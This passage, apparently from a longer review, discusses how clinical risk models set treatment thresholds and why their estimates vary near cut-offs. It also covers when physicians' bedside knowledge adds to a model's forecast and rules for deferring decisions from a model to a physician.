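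Researchers can use the same ratio to compare models by the decisions they lead to. *The clinical usefulness of guideline-based strategies*, a study of suspected urinary infections in nursing homes, used net benefit, which is the number of patients correctly classified as infected minus *H*/*B* times the number of false alarms, all divided by the total number of patients. With a 10% threshold, nine false alarms cancel out one correct treatment. Treating 100 patients who each have an 11% risk would help 11 and needlessly treat 89, for a net benefit of (11 − 89/9)/100, or about 0.01. For 100 patients at 50%, the net benefit would be 0.44.

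### Asking prescribers what the outcomes are worth

The formula needs values for *H* and *B*, and these are hard to measure when some of the harm falls on other people. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* illustrates this problem with data from a children's hospital in Cambodia. Its model estimated the probability that ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, would not work. Switching to a second-line drug whenever that probability exceeded 21% would have covered all 15 resistant infections in the test data, but 14 of the 33 children with susceptible infections would have received the second-line drug unnecessarily.

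The researchers found it difficult to put a value on the future resistance that such prescribing might cause. They suggested choosing a threshold by clinical judgement and working out the values it implies. A threshold of 21% implies that covering one resistant infection is worth about 3.8 times the harm of one unnecessary second-line prescription. A physician who finds that ratio too high or too low can adjust the threshold.

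Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, derived the values by asking 49 British prescribers, from general practitioners to intensive-care doctors, to rank 13 fictional antibiotics for a urinary infection. The drugs differed in six characteristics, including toxicity, whether patients could take them by mouth, and whether they belonged to the World Health Organization's Access category of antibiotics thought less likely to promote resistance. A statistical model estimated how much each characteristic affected the rankings. Being specific to urinary infections counted most in a drug's favour, and toxicity counted most against it.

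The resulting algorithm gives each real antibiotic a value for each patient:

*U* = *p* × (*O* + *C* + *S*).

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the drug will work against the patient's bacteria. *O* is higher when the predicted risks of side effects are low, and *C* reflects fixed characteristics such as the drug's category. *S* is higher for drugs that doctors can give intravenously, and it grows exponentially with the severity of the illness. The algorithm picks the drug with the highest *U*.

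In effect, the threshold changes with the patient's condition. Suppose a narrow-spectrum oral drug has a bracketed total of 10, while a broad-spectrum intravenous drug has a total of 7, including 1 from *S*, and a 95% chance of working. For a patient with the mildest illness, the algorithm selects the narrow drug if its chance of working is above 67%. One step up the four-level severity scale, *S* rises to 2.7 and the threshold to 83%. Two steps up, the algorithm selects the broad drug even if the narrow one is certain to work.

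Howard and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 336 emergency patients in Boston whose urine had grown bacteria. The algorithm chose a drug that worked against the bacteria in 83.6% of cases, and the patients' doctors did in 79.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm chose a drug that was both effective and in the Access category in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. One would expect it to choose more Access drugs, since the prescribers' weights favor them, but it is more informative that it did so without a loss of effectiveness.

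The study does not provide a threshold for deciding whether to treat. Its algorithm applies only after a doctor has decided to give an antibiotic, because the researchers lacked the data to compare treatment with no treatment. For many of these patients, whether to treat may have been a harder decision than which antibiotic to give, since 48% had no coded diagnosis of a urinary infection and a third had no recorded symptom that might suggest one. A similar exercise could estimate *H* and *B* by including "no antibiotic" among the options.

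The values also depended on whom the researchers asked. Gentamicin had the highest median value across the Boston patients when the weights came from intensive-care doctors or surgeons, but nitrofurantoin, an oral drug, ranked highest with the other specialties' weights. Only five general practitioners took part, and no patients did.

### Why information is worth most near the threshold

Given a treatment threshold, we can calculate how much another fact about the patient would be worth. Suppose a perfect test could show whether the infection is present. If the patient's risk is above the threshold, the physician would otherwise treat, so the test's benefit is avoiding needless treatment, worth (1 − *p*)*H* on average. If the risk is below the threshold, the benefit is finding an infection that would have gone untreated, worth *pB* on average. The test is worth most at the threshold, where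 these two values are equal.

Bedside information is rarely perfect. Imagine a physician's assessment that is positive in 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected ones, including among patients with the same estimated risk. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, the values are as follows:

| Estimated risk | Expected gain from treating | Value of a perfect test | Value of the physician's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
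| 2% | −0.8 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9% | −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 11% | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 0.10 | 0 |

At an estimated risk of 11%, a positive assessment by the physician raises the risk to 33% and a negative one lowers it to 3%, so the assessment determines whether to treat. At 50%, a negative assessment lowers the risk only to 20%, which is still above the treatment threshold, so the physician would treat the patient either way. The assessment can change the decision only for patients with estimates between about 3% and 31%.

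A hospital with these values that deferred near-even estimates would therefore spend its physicians' time on patients whose treatment they would seldom have reason to change. Deferring borderline risks would use that time better, but would still achieve little if the physician had no new information, because the wrong choice at 11% loses only 0.1 on average. An untreated patient at 11% who has the infection loses 9, far more than the average, but nobody can identify that patient from the model's data.

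Learning more about the risk can also be valuable. Suppose an 11% estimate is the average of two equally plausible risks for patients with this record, 2% and 20%. The best decision for now is to treat, with an expected gain of 0.1. If the physician could find out which risk was correct, they would treat only at 20%, where the gain is 1, and the expected gain would rise to 0.5. If the two possible risks were 10.5% and 11.5%, finding out which was correct would not increase the expected gain, because the physician would treat either way.

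### How much estimates vary near a treatment cut-off

Estimates near 50% can vary a lot without affecting treatment. Riley and Collins simulated a population in which half of the people had the outcome and fitted 1,000 models, each to a different sample of 100 people. One person's true risk was about 50%, but the models' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. With samples of 5,000, the estimates still differed from the true risk by up to about 10 percentage points. But if the treatment threshold were 10%, all of these estimates would lead to the same decision.

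Small variations in a risk estimate matter more when it is close to the threshold. If sampling error can move a logistic model's score by 0.4 in either direction, an estimate of 11% could become anything from about 8% to 16%, a range that includes values on both sides of a 10% threshold.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, measured this variation for cardiovascular disease, using British general-practice records. They fitted a model to about 1.9 million women to get a reference estimate of each woman's ten-year risk. They then drew 1,000 smaller random samples of each size and fitted the same kind of model to each sample. The two smallest sizes came from published rules for the minimum number of patients a model needs. The table shows the median AUC, the typical spread in the middle 90% of estimates for a woman with a reference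 risk of 9–10%, and how often a model put someone with a reference risk of 14–15% below the 10% threshold for statins.

| Women in each sample | Median AUC | Spread at 9–10% risk (percentage points) | People at 14–15% placed below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.857 | 14.4 | 26.9% |
| 2,954 | 0.863 | 9.6 | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.867 | 5.2 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.868 | 2.3 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 1.6 | under 0.01% |

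The AUC hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, so it is a poor indicator of the instability. Keeping only the third of models with the best AUCs reduced the spread at 10,000 women from 5.2 points to 4.3. The instability matters in practice because several established cardiovascular models, including the American Pooled Cohort Equations, were developed on around 10,000 people or fewer per sex. QRISK3, the British model, used nearly 8 million people.

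The instability had a modest effect on net benefit across the whole population. At the 10% threshold, the median net benefit among women was 0.020 with the smallest samples and 0.022 with the largest, a difference equivalent to two correctly treated women in every 1,000. Many of the people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treating and not treating have similar expected values. The loss is larger for someone whose risk is 14.5% but whom the model puts below 10%. With *H* = 1 and *B* = 9, that loss is 0.45, more than four times the loss at 11%.

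Even with large samples, different techniques can give the same person different risk estimates. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 cardiovascular models using the records of 3.66 million people in England. All had AUCs of about 0.87. For people whose QRISK3 risk was 9.5% to 10.5%, one random forest gave estimates from 2.9% to 9.2% and one neural network from 2.4% to 7.2%. QRISK3 put 223,815 people above a 7.5% threshold, but 57.8% of them fell below it when the researchers used another model. Of the 691,664 people QRISK3 put at or below the threshold, 13.6% moved above it.

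Part of this disagreement came from a systematic error. Many people leave their general practice within ten years, and most of the machine-learning models counted them as having stayed healthy. Suppose 100 people have a ten-year risk of 10%, with events spread evenly over the decade, and half the people move away after five years. The practice would record only seven or eight of the ten events, so a model that ignored the departures would underestimate the risk. This helps explain why the random forest and neural network estimates were below QRISK3's for nearly everyone in the group. A physician could reasonably prefer QRISK3 here because it accounts for departures, rather than treat all 19 estimates as equally credible.

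That error doesn't account for all of the variation. The random forest's highest estimates were about three times its lowest among people whose QRISK3 scores were almost identical. The same technique also gave different estimates in different software packages, and adding predictors did not make the models more consistent.

The ovarian-cancer experiment by Barreñada and colleagues lets us compare the two sources of disagreement. Patients with an estimated cancer risk above 10% would go to a specialist surgeon. When only the random sample varied, an average of 6% of models trained on 400 patients gave a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient, compared with 1% of models trained on 10,000. When the technique, measurements and hospital also varied, the average was 12% with 400 patients and still 11% with 10,000. These averages cover all 100 test patients, including those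 whose risk was far from 10%, so disagreement about borderline patients must have been more common.

### Telling physicians and patients how uncertain an estimate is

Most calculators show a single number, which hides this variation. Riley and colleagues recommend that developers also report an uncertainty interval. In one of their examples, a model for death after a heart attack was fitted to 500 patients, 35 of whom died. It estimated one person's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A physician who sees only the 24% cannot tell that the data are also compatible with a risk less than half or more than double that.

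When *H* and *B* are fixed, the decision for now depends only on the average risk. In the prostate example, accounting for uncertainty lowered the estimate just enough to reverse the recommendation, but with *H* = 1 and *B* = 19 the expected gain from a biopsy changed only from 0.02 to −0.06. The interval is more useful for deciding whether to get more information first. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, for instance, a physician might order another test. They cite Fanconi and colleagues, who developed a model of emergency care after chemotherapy and proposed getting more information on every patient whose interval included the 20% threshold.

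How much an interval matters also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even the upper end is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy 40-year-old, who could gain many years from early treatment, might want more tests.

Patients also differ in whether they want to hear about the uncertainty. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure had been. They said that knowing the interval might have led to a different choice of treatment, but accepted that some families would not want this information. Riley and colleagues advise against giving this information to every patient by default, because it can cause anxiety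 and is hard to explain on top of the risk itself.

An interval can also be too narrow. If it comes from refitting a model to samples of the same data, it reflects only estimation uncertainty and leaves out the differences between techniques and hospitals that Barreñada and colleagues found. Outcomes at a new hospital can reveal some of the missing error. In a validation of a breast-cancer model described by Riley and colleagues, the observed risk of recurrence among women with an estimate of 20% was somewhere between 25% and 45%. A physician using a 30% threshold would have considered these women clearly below it, though many of them may have belonged above it.

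## What physicians know that a model does not

In the worked example above, the physician's assessment separated infected from uninfected patients who had the same estimated risk. Real physicians can do this only if they know something about a patient that the model can't get from the record. They often learn such facts by examining or talking to the patient. They also form impressions that seem informative but aren't, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how well experts can tell the two apart.

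### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for departing from a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to estimate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have estimated a weight for them, but they obviously make a trip to the cinema much less likely. The professor's record looks ordinary, but he is atypical because of a decisive fact missing from it.

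How strong such a fact must be depends on how far the estimate is from the decision threshold. Let *L* be how often the fact occurs among patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs among patients without it, counting only patients with the same estimated risk. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × *L*.

A 10% treatment threshold corresponds to odds of 1/9. A patient with a 50% risk of infection has odds of 1, so a reassuring fact would have to be more than nine times as common among uninfected patients as among infected ones to reverse the decision to treat. For a patient at 11%, it would only have to be slightly over 1.1 times as common. Weak bedside evidence can therefore change the decision in a borderline case, but overriding an estimate far from the threshold takes much stronger evidence.

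In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that people see too many exceptions like the broken leg. They argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula introduce more errors than they correct. For example, a physician might override 20 yes-or-no predictions because of facts as clear as a fracture and be right in 18 cases, a net gain of 16 correct predictions. If the same physician overrode another 100 on weaker grounds and was right in 35, the net loss would be 30, and following the formula every time would have been better. Dawes and his co-authors thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

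Leli and Filskov compared a statistical rule with experienced clinicians at diagnosing progressive brain impairment from intelligence tests. The rule classified 83% of new patients correctly. The clinicians classified 58% correctly from the same test results, and 75% when they also saw the rule's conclusion. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

American bail hearings provide a much larger record of overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Bail hearings differ from medical examinations, so these proportions may not apply to physicians, and medicine has little comparable evidence.

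There is far more evidence on how clinicians and formulas compare overall. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is a reason not to assume that everything a physician learns by talking to a patient improves the forecast.

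These averages don't show whether physicians or formulas do better with atypical patients. A formula can have higher average accuracy because it is slightly more accurate for hundreds of ordinary patients, even if the physician recognised every exception. To find out whether physicians have useful information that the formula lacks, researchers have to compare patients the formula can't distinguish.

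### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, devised a test for whether physicians use information that an algorithm does not. They group patients whom the algorithm can't tell apart and check whether physicians' decisions still predict which of them do badly.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency physicians must decide whether to admit such patients. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which converts nine characteristics, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting, into a total from 0 to 23. The guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted the outcome as bad if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died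 within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction of a bad outcome.

The strictest version of the test compares patients with identical values for all nine characteristics. No algorithm limited to those values could tell these patients apart, so a physician who can must have information the algorithm lacks. On average, the physicians' decisions did contain extra information. But the 2,893 patients used at this stage fell into 669 groups averaging about four patients each, too few per group to show whose care benefits from a physician's opinion. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) had reached the same general conclusion about bleeding patients with an earlier test.

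A looser comparison uses patients with the same total score. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with scores from 6 to 11, and among those just above and just below the cut-off for admission. Patients near the cut-off are borderline cases for treatment, so the result is direct evidence that physicians can add something there. It is weaker evidence that physicians have private information, because two patients can reach the same total in different ways, and a physician might be weighing the nine characteristics better than the score does.

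Alur and colleagues therefore looked for a version between these extremes. They choose a class of models and look for groups of patients within which no model in the class is of any real use. If *X* is the record, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) a model's prediction, a group *S* qualifies when

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

for every model *f* in the class, where *α* is a small tolerance. The covariance is near zero when higher predictions within the group don't go with worse outcomes.

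Suppose 40 of 100 patients in such a group have a bad outcome. A model can do no better than give all 100 a risk of 40%, for an average squared error of 0.24. Suppose physicians admit 70 of them, including 36 of the 40. The risk is then 51% among admitted patients and 13% among those sent home, and using these two estimates reduces the error to about 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is always at least four times the squared covariance between the physicians' decisions and the outcomes, apart from an allowance of 2*α*. The covariance here is 0.36 − 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.08, which guarantees a reduction of 0.026. The actual reduction is 0.030. The method ignores physicians' decisions in groups where they are unrelated to outcomes.

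The analysis of the bleeding patients used the class of decision trees with at most three successive splits on the nine characteristics and the total score, which produced seven groups. In the 724 patients set aside for testing, physicians' decisions remained correlated with outcomes within the groups, most strongly in group 4. A more elaborate model might have extracted some of the information in those decisions from the nine characteristics, so the result doesn't prove that all of it came from what physicians observed at the bedside.

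The outcome definition could also make physicians look better informed than they were. Urgent procedures count as bad outcomes, and admitting a patient could make one more likely by putting the patient closer to a specialist who can perform it. Alur and colleagues reply that the specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency physician, and that they counted the return of patients who had gone home. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

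### What the extra information was worth

Adding physicians' decisions to the estimates made little difference to average accuracy. The mean squared error across the 724 patients fell from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. One reason is that physicians admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome. A physician who puts the risk at 15% and one who puts it at 90% may both admit the patient, so their risk estimates can't be inferred from the decision alone. Researchers might learn more by asking physicians for a probability.

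Alur and colleagues then considered all 2,187 policies that, for each of the seven groups, either admit everyone, send everyone home or defer to the physician. One policy defers in every group except the highest-risk one, where it admits everyone. The physicians also admitted everyone in that group, so the policy's results are the same as theirs and it saves a little time on 7.6% of decisions. Another policy defers only in group 4 and automates 86% of decisions. The table compares this second policy with the physicians and with simple cut-offs on the score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a bad outcome who would be in hospital, and specificity is the share of the others who would go home. The last row comes from the 724 test patients.

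| Rule for admission | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 73% | 84% |
| Defer to physicians only in group 4 | 97.4% | 46.4% |

If 42% of the test patients had a bad outcome, deferring to physicians only in group 4 would miss about seven more of these patients than the physicians did and avoid about 98 needless admissions. This is worthwhile only if missing one such patient is less than 14 times as bad as one needless admission. Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, which rules the policy out.

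Admitting everyone with a score above 2, without asking a physician, achieves nearly the same result. Most of the policy's improvement in specificity therefore seems to come from sending more low-risk patients home, and only a little from the physicians' knowledge of group 4.

The share of patients who benefit may be larger in other tasks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the method to X-ray classification, where algorithms often outperformed people on average. Human judgement could still improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify those patients in advance, which deferral requires.

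### Forecasts for the same patients

Studies compare how well clinicians and a model forecast the same patients' outcomes. The results depend heavily on whether the clinicians have met the patients.

In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' forecasts with those of a neural network. On weekdays over four months, a research assistant on the general medical ward of a Toronto hospital asked nurses, residents and attending physicians which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. They made 3,374 forecasts covering 960 admissions, 61 of which ended in death or included intensive care. The neural network used vital signs, blood tests and basic patient details, and updated its estimate every six hours.

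Neither the clinicians nor the model was clearly better overall. On the F1 score, which combines the share of deteriorating patients caught with the share of alarms that are correct, clinicians got 0.33 and the model 0.32. The model had the higher AUC, 0.77 against 0.64, but the clinicians gave only yes-or-no answers, which can't rank the patients within each category. The model was more accurate for intensive-care admissions but not for deaths.

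The clinicians and the model mostly worried about different patients. Of about 88 patients whom one or both considered high-risk, they agreed on only 11. The outcomes were as follows:

| Clinician's forecast | Model's forecast | Died or needed intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | High risk | 60.0% |
| Low risk | High risk | 34.8% |
| High risk | Low risk | 26.5% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 3.7% |

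Among patients the model rated low-risk, the chance of deterioration rose from 3.7% to 26.5% when a clinician was concerned. This is consistent with clinicians noticing something missing from the data. A rule that defers to clinicians only when the model is uncertain could easily miss these patients, because the model rated them low-risk. A clinician's reassurance was much less reliable. More than a third of the patients flagged by the model but not by the clinician deteriorated, so ignoring the model's alarm in those cases would have been dangerous.

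Some of the clinicians' success may be circular, since a physician who expects a patient to deteriorate may arrange a transfer to intensive care sooner. The two middle rows also include only about 20 patients who deteriorated between them. Counting patients as high-risk if either the clinician or the model rated them so caught 49% of deteriorations, 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. About a third of these alarms were correct, roughly the same share as for clinicians alone.

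Physicians who haven't met the patient lack the extra information that the broken-leg argument depends on. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) gave four hospital physicians the records of 100 emergency patients with sepsis in Maastricht and asked who would die within 31 days. The records contained the same kinds of clinical and laboratory data that the model used. The model identified 92% of those who died and the physicians 72%, while both correctly classified about three-quarters of the survivors.

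Only 13 of the 100 patients died. The model caught 12 of those deaths, and the physicians caught between nine and ten on average. The published interval for the model's sensitivity runs from 87% to 95%, but an exact calculation for 12 out of 13 gives about 64% to nearly 100%. The model's estimates may also have been too high. The researchers counted an estimated risk above 50% as a prediction of death, and the reported figures imply that about 31 patients had estimates that high, of whom 12 died. The study suggests that a model can combine blood tests better than a physician reading them, but the study can't measure what a physician would have learned by examining the patients.

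*When performance is not enough* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2023) also used past records. Eight physicians in Berlin had up to 30 minutes to estimate each kidney transplant patient's risk of a serious infection within 90 days. Across 120 patients, the AUC was 0.72 for the model and 0.63 for the physicians. Of the 38 infections, both detected 16, the model alone detected 11, the physicians alone detected two, and neither detected the other nine.

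These counts suggest that the physicians had little to add, but they also imply that the model detected 27 of 38 infections, or 71%, whereas the paper reports a sensitivity of 58% at the same cut-off. The researchers probably calculated the 58% on different data, because the reported share of correct alarms fits the full database, where about 12% of records preceded an infection, far better than the study sample, where 32% did. The counts also leave out false alarms, so they can't show which forecasts were better.

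Seeing the model's estimate didn't help physicians overall, and their AUC with it was 0.62. Junior physicians had a higher AUC with the estimate than without it (0.64 compared with 0.58), while senior physicians had a lower one (0.61 compared with 0.68). But each physician assessed different patients with and without the estimate, and four physicians per group are too few to explain why the groups differed.

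None of these three studies reported separate results for patients with rare data or for estimates close to the decision threshold, so they don't show whether physicians or models do better on the patients a deferral rule would select. A Danish study of antibiotic prescribing, discussed later, addresses this question for the middle range of risk.

### Errors at both ends of heart-attack risk

Physicians may also make large errors when a model's prediction has high confidence. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, studied decisions to test emergency patients for a blocked heart artery. They trained a model on three-quarters of 246,265 visits from 2012 to 2015 to predict whether a test would find a blockage, using 16,381 variables from the patients' earlier records. They then compared its predictions with physicians' decisions in the remaining quarter.

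Physicians tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. Tests found a blockage in 14.3% of tested patients overall but in only 1.6% of those in the lowest-risk group, where testing cost $1.35 million for each year of life gained. In the highest-risk group, 52% of tests found a blockage and testing cost about $46,000 per year of life gained, yet physicians left 45% of the group untested.

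Physicians may have left some patients whom the model rated as high-risk untested because they had information the model lacked. A patient's pain might have been clearly muscular, or the patient might have been too frail to treat. Nobody has test results for the untested patients, so Obermeyer and Mullainathan looked at what happened to them afterwards. After they excluded frail patients and those with a heart problem diagnosed at the visit, 15.6% of the untested high-risk patients had a cardiac event or died within 30 days. Physicians generally consider a risk of 2% high enough to justify testing.

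The physicians may still have recognised the danger and judged treatment pointless, so the researchers looked for signs that no one had suspected a heart problem. An electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, are cheap enough that physicians order them on slight suspicion. Among the untested high-risk patients, 19% had no electrocardiogram, and 4.9% of these went on to have an adverse event. 41% had no troponin test, and 6.6% of these went on to have an adverse event. These omissions are hard to attribute to better knowledge of the heart risk.

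Some triage shifts send more patients for testing than others, and patients arrive on one shift or another almost at random. Overall, patients had the same rates of heart attack and death on high-testing and low-testing shifts. But among the 1% to 2% of patients with the highest predicted risk, those on high-testing shifts were 32% less likely to die over the following year. If physicians had been leaving high-risk patients untested for good reasons, more testing should not have helped those patients.

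Obermeyer and Mullainathan conclude that physicians use too simple a picture of risk, closer to a 50-variable model than to the full model. Physicians give too much weight to symptoms such as chest pain, which textbooks describe as typical of heart attacks and which physicians notice first, and too little to measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. This may explain how a physician can have valuable private information and still make a worse decision, since attention to what is visible at the bedside can displace attention to the record.

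The researchers estimate that the best use of testing would keep 38% of the existing tests and add new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Most of the patients whose care would change are far from the decision threshold. A hospital that deferred to physicians only on borderline cases would leave these decisions to the model, which is sensible on this evidence. Letting physicians freely override the model for patients at very high or very low risk could bring back both overtesting and undertesting.

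### Models that learn from physicians' suspicion

A model can appear to outperform physicians while relying on their judgment, because hospital records contain physicians' actions as well as patients' measurements. If a physician orders a troponin test because a patient looks unwell, the order itself is a sign of danger, whatever the result.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues measured how well a model can predict outcomes from such signs. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using only patients' basic details, facts about the admission, and the items charged on the first day. The charges show that a patient had a chest X-ray or two troponin tests, but not what the tests found. The table compares the resulting AUCs with published results for models that used full records from two hospitals,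 including notes, vital signs and test results.

| Outcome | Charges only | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues infer that models of this kind largely reflect what clinicians already suspect. The comparison isn't exact, because the patients and hospitals differed, and the charges-only models had no data from after midnight on the first day. Most of the charges-only models' performance also came from patients' basic details and facts about the admission, not all of which reflect clinical suspicion. An older patient, for example, is more likely to die whatever anyone suspects.

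The models in the head-to-head studies had access to the same kind of sign. Van Doorn and colleagues gave their model information on whether each blood test was present, and Verma and colleagues included the time since each measurement. Roller and colleagues noticed that the number of laboratory values was itself a good indication that something was wrong. The physicians in Maastricht and Berlin were thus compared with models that drew on the judgement of the colleagues who had treated the patients.

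A model that uses test orders to predict risk can miss the same disease the physician misses. If no one suspects sepsis, no one orders the tests, and the model may estimate a lower risk because they are absent. The model can also overestimate risk when a physician orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the disease, because the order itself still raises the estimate. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe this second case and warn that the high estimate could lead the physician to do needless further investigation. The physician should override the estimate, since it partly reflects a suspicion that the physician has since dropped.

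### Systems that read the notes

Much of what only the physician knows can become available to a model once someone writes it down. A six-predictor model could not distinguish the patient with a swollen leg who had major surgery two weeks earlier from an ordinary patient, but the operation would probably appear in the physician's notes. A system that reads the notes could take the operation into account, even if it were too rare for anyone to have given it a weight.

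Early results showed that notes contain a good deal of prognostic information. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) described NYUTron, a language model trained on the notes of a New York hospital system. In a small comparison, NYUTron and six physicians read notes on the same 20 patients and predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. At the same rate of false alarms, NYUTron identified nine of the 11 patients who returned, while the median physician identified about half.

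Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to two attending physicians and to o1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. Other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing their source. With only the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, and the two physicians did so in 55% and 50%. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians, a difference that could be due to chance.

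The result contradicts the old claim that only physicians can make sense of an untidy written history. But the two physicians were reading about patients they had not met, so the study doesn't show how o1 compares with a physician at the bedside. All the readers did better at admission, when the record included what the treating physicians had found by examining and questioning the patient. The task was to name a diagnosis rather than estimate a risk, and the study wasn't designed to compare performance on atypical patients or borderline risks.

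The later version of COMPOSER, the sepsis model, reads patients' notes in uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) reports that in 2,500 hospital visits, the combined system detected 72% of sepsis cases, and 53% of its alarms were correct. Chart reviewers found that 62% of the false alarms were for patients who had a bacterial infection. The system uses the notes to decide some cases that an ordinary deferral rule would have sent to a physician. The researchers did not test whether a physician would have decided them better.

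Some of what physicians know never reaches the notes. When Roller and colleagues had earlier asked physicians to justify their risk estimates, some reasons were that a patient seemed fit or did not appear to be taking the prescribed drugs. Databases contain only some of these impressions, mostly as text. Physicians also learn things minutes or hours before they write them down, which matters in an emergency. Newer models will probably get more out of the same text than o1 did, but they can't use unrecorded facts.

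A model that reads notes also depends more on clinicians' suspicions. A note that mentions possible sepsis shows what the physician fears more plainly than any order for a blood test. Obermeyer and Mullainathan found high-risk patients who had not received even an electrocardiogram, and the notes from those visits may not have mentioned the heart. A system would have had to identify their risk from the measurements and earlier history, as the researchers' model did.

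## Rules for deciding whether the model or the physician decides

Physicians can use what they know about a patient only if the decision reaches them. The oldest rule for referring decisions to them depends only on the model's estimate. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for recognising printed characters, studied in 1957 and 1970 how a machine could make fewer errors by refusing to classify some characters. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises this approach as a rule in which abstaining carries a fixed penalty *c* and the machine should predict only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

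### A fixed cost for abstaining

Suppose every wrong prediction, false positive or false negative, carries a penalty of 1, and every abstention carries a penalty of *c*. If the model estimates a probability *p*, the chance that its best prediction is wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Chow's rule is to abstain when that chance exceeds *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the model abstains on every estimate between 20% and 80%. With *c* at 0.5 or above, it never abstains, because the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* is never more than 0.5.

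In a hospital, *c* has to cover everything that follows an abstention, including the physician's time and mistakes. A fixed *c* therefore implies that physicians do equally well with every kind of patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove that Chow's approach is the special case of deferral in which the person who takes over has the same expected loss on every case. If consultations were free, *c* = 0.2 would mean that physicians misjudge 20% of simple cases and 20% of puzzling ones.

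Chow's rule also assumes that the model's risk estimates are accurate. Imagine a group of patients with an estimated risk of 90%, of whom only 70% have the disease. With *c* = 0.2, the model decides these cases itself because it expects to be wrong about only 10% of them. It is actually wrong about 30%, which is above the 20% threshold, so deferring to a physician would have been better. The patient with a temperature of 34°C and an estimated risk of 0.25% would not reach a physician under this rule unless the hospital added a separate check for unfamiliar records.

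### Comparing the model with the physician

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with the physician's accuracy on similar patients. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide these cases if the physician is even worse.

Let *a* be the proportion of patients with a given record whom the physician would judge correctly, and *c* the cost of asking the physician, measured in errors. The combined error is lowest if the model defers whenever *a* − *c* is at least the chance that its own best guess is right:

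*a* − *c* ≥ max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

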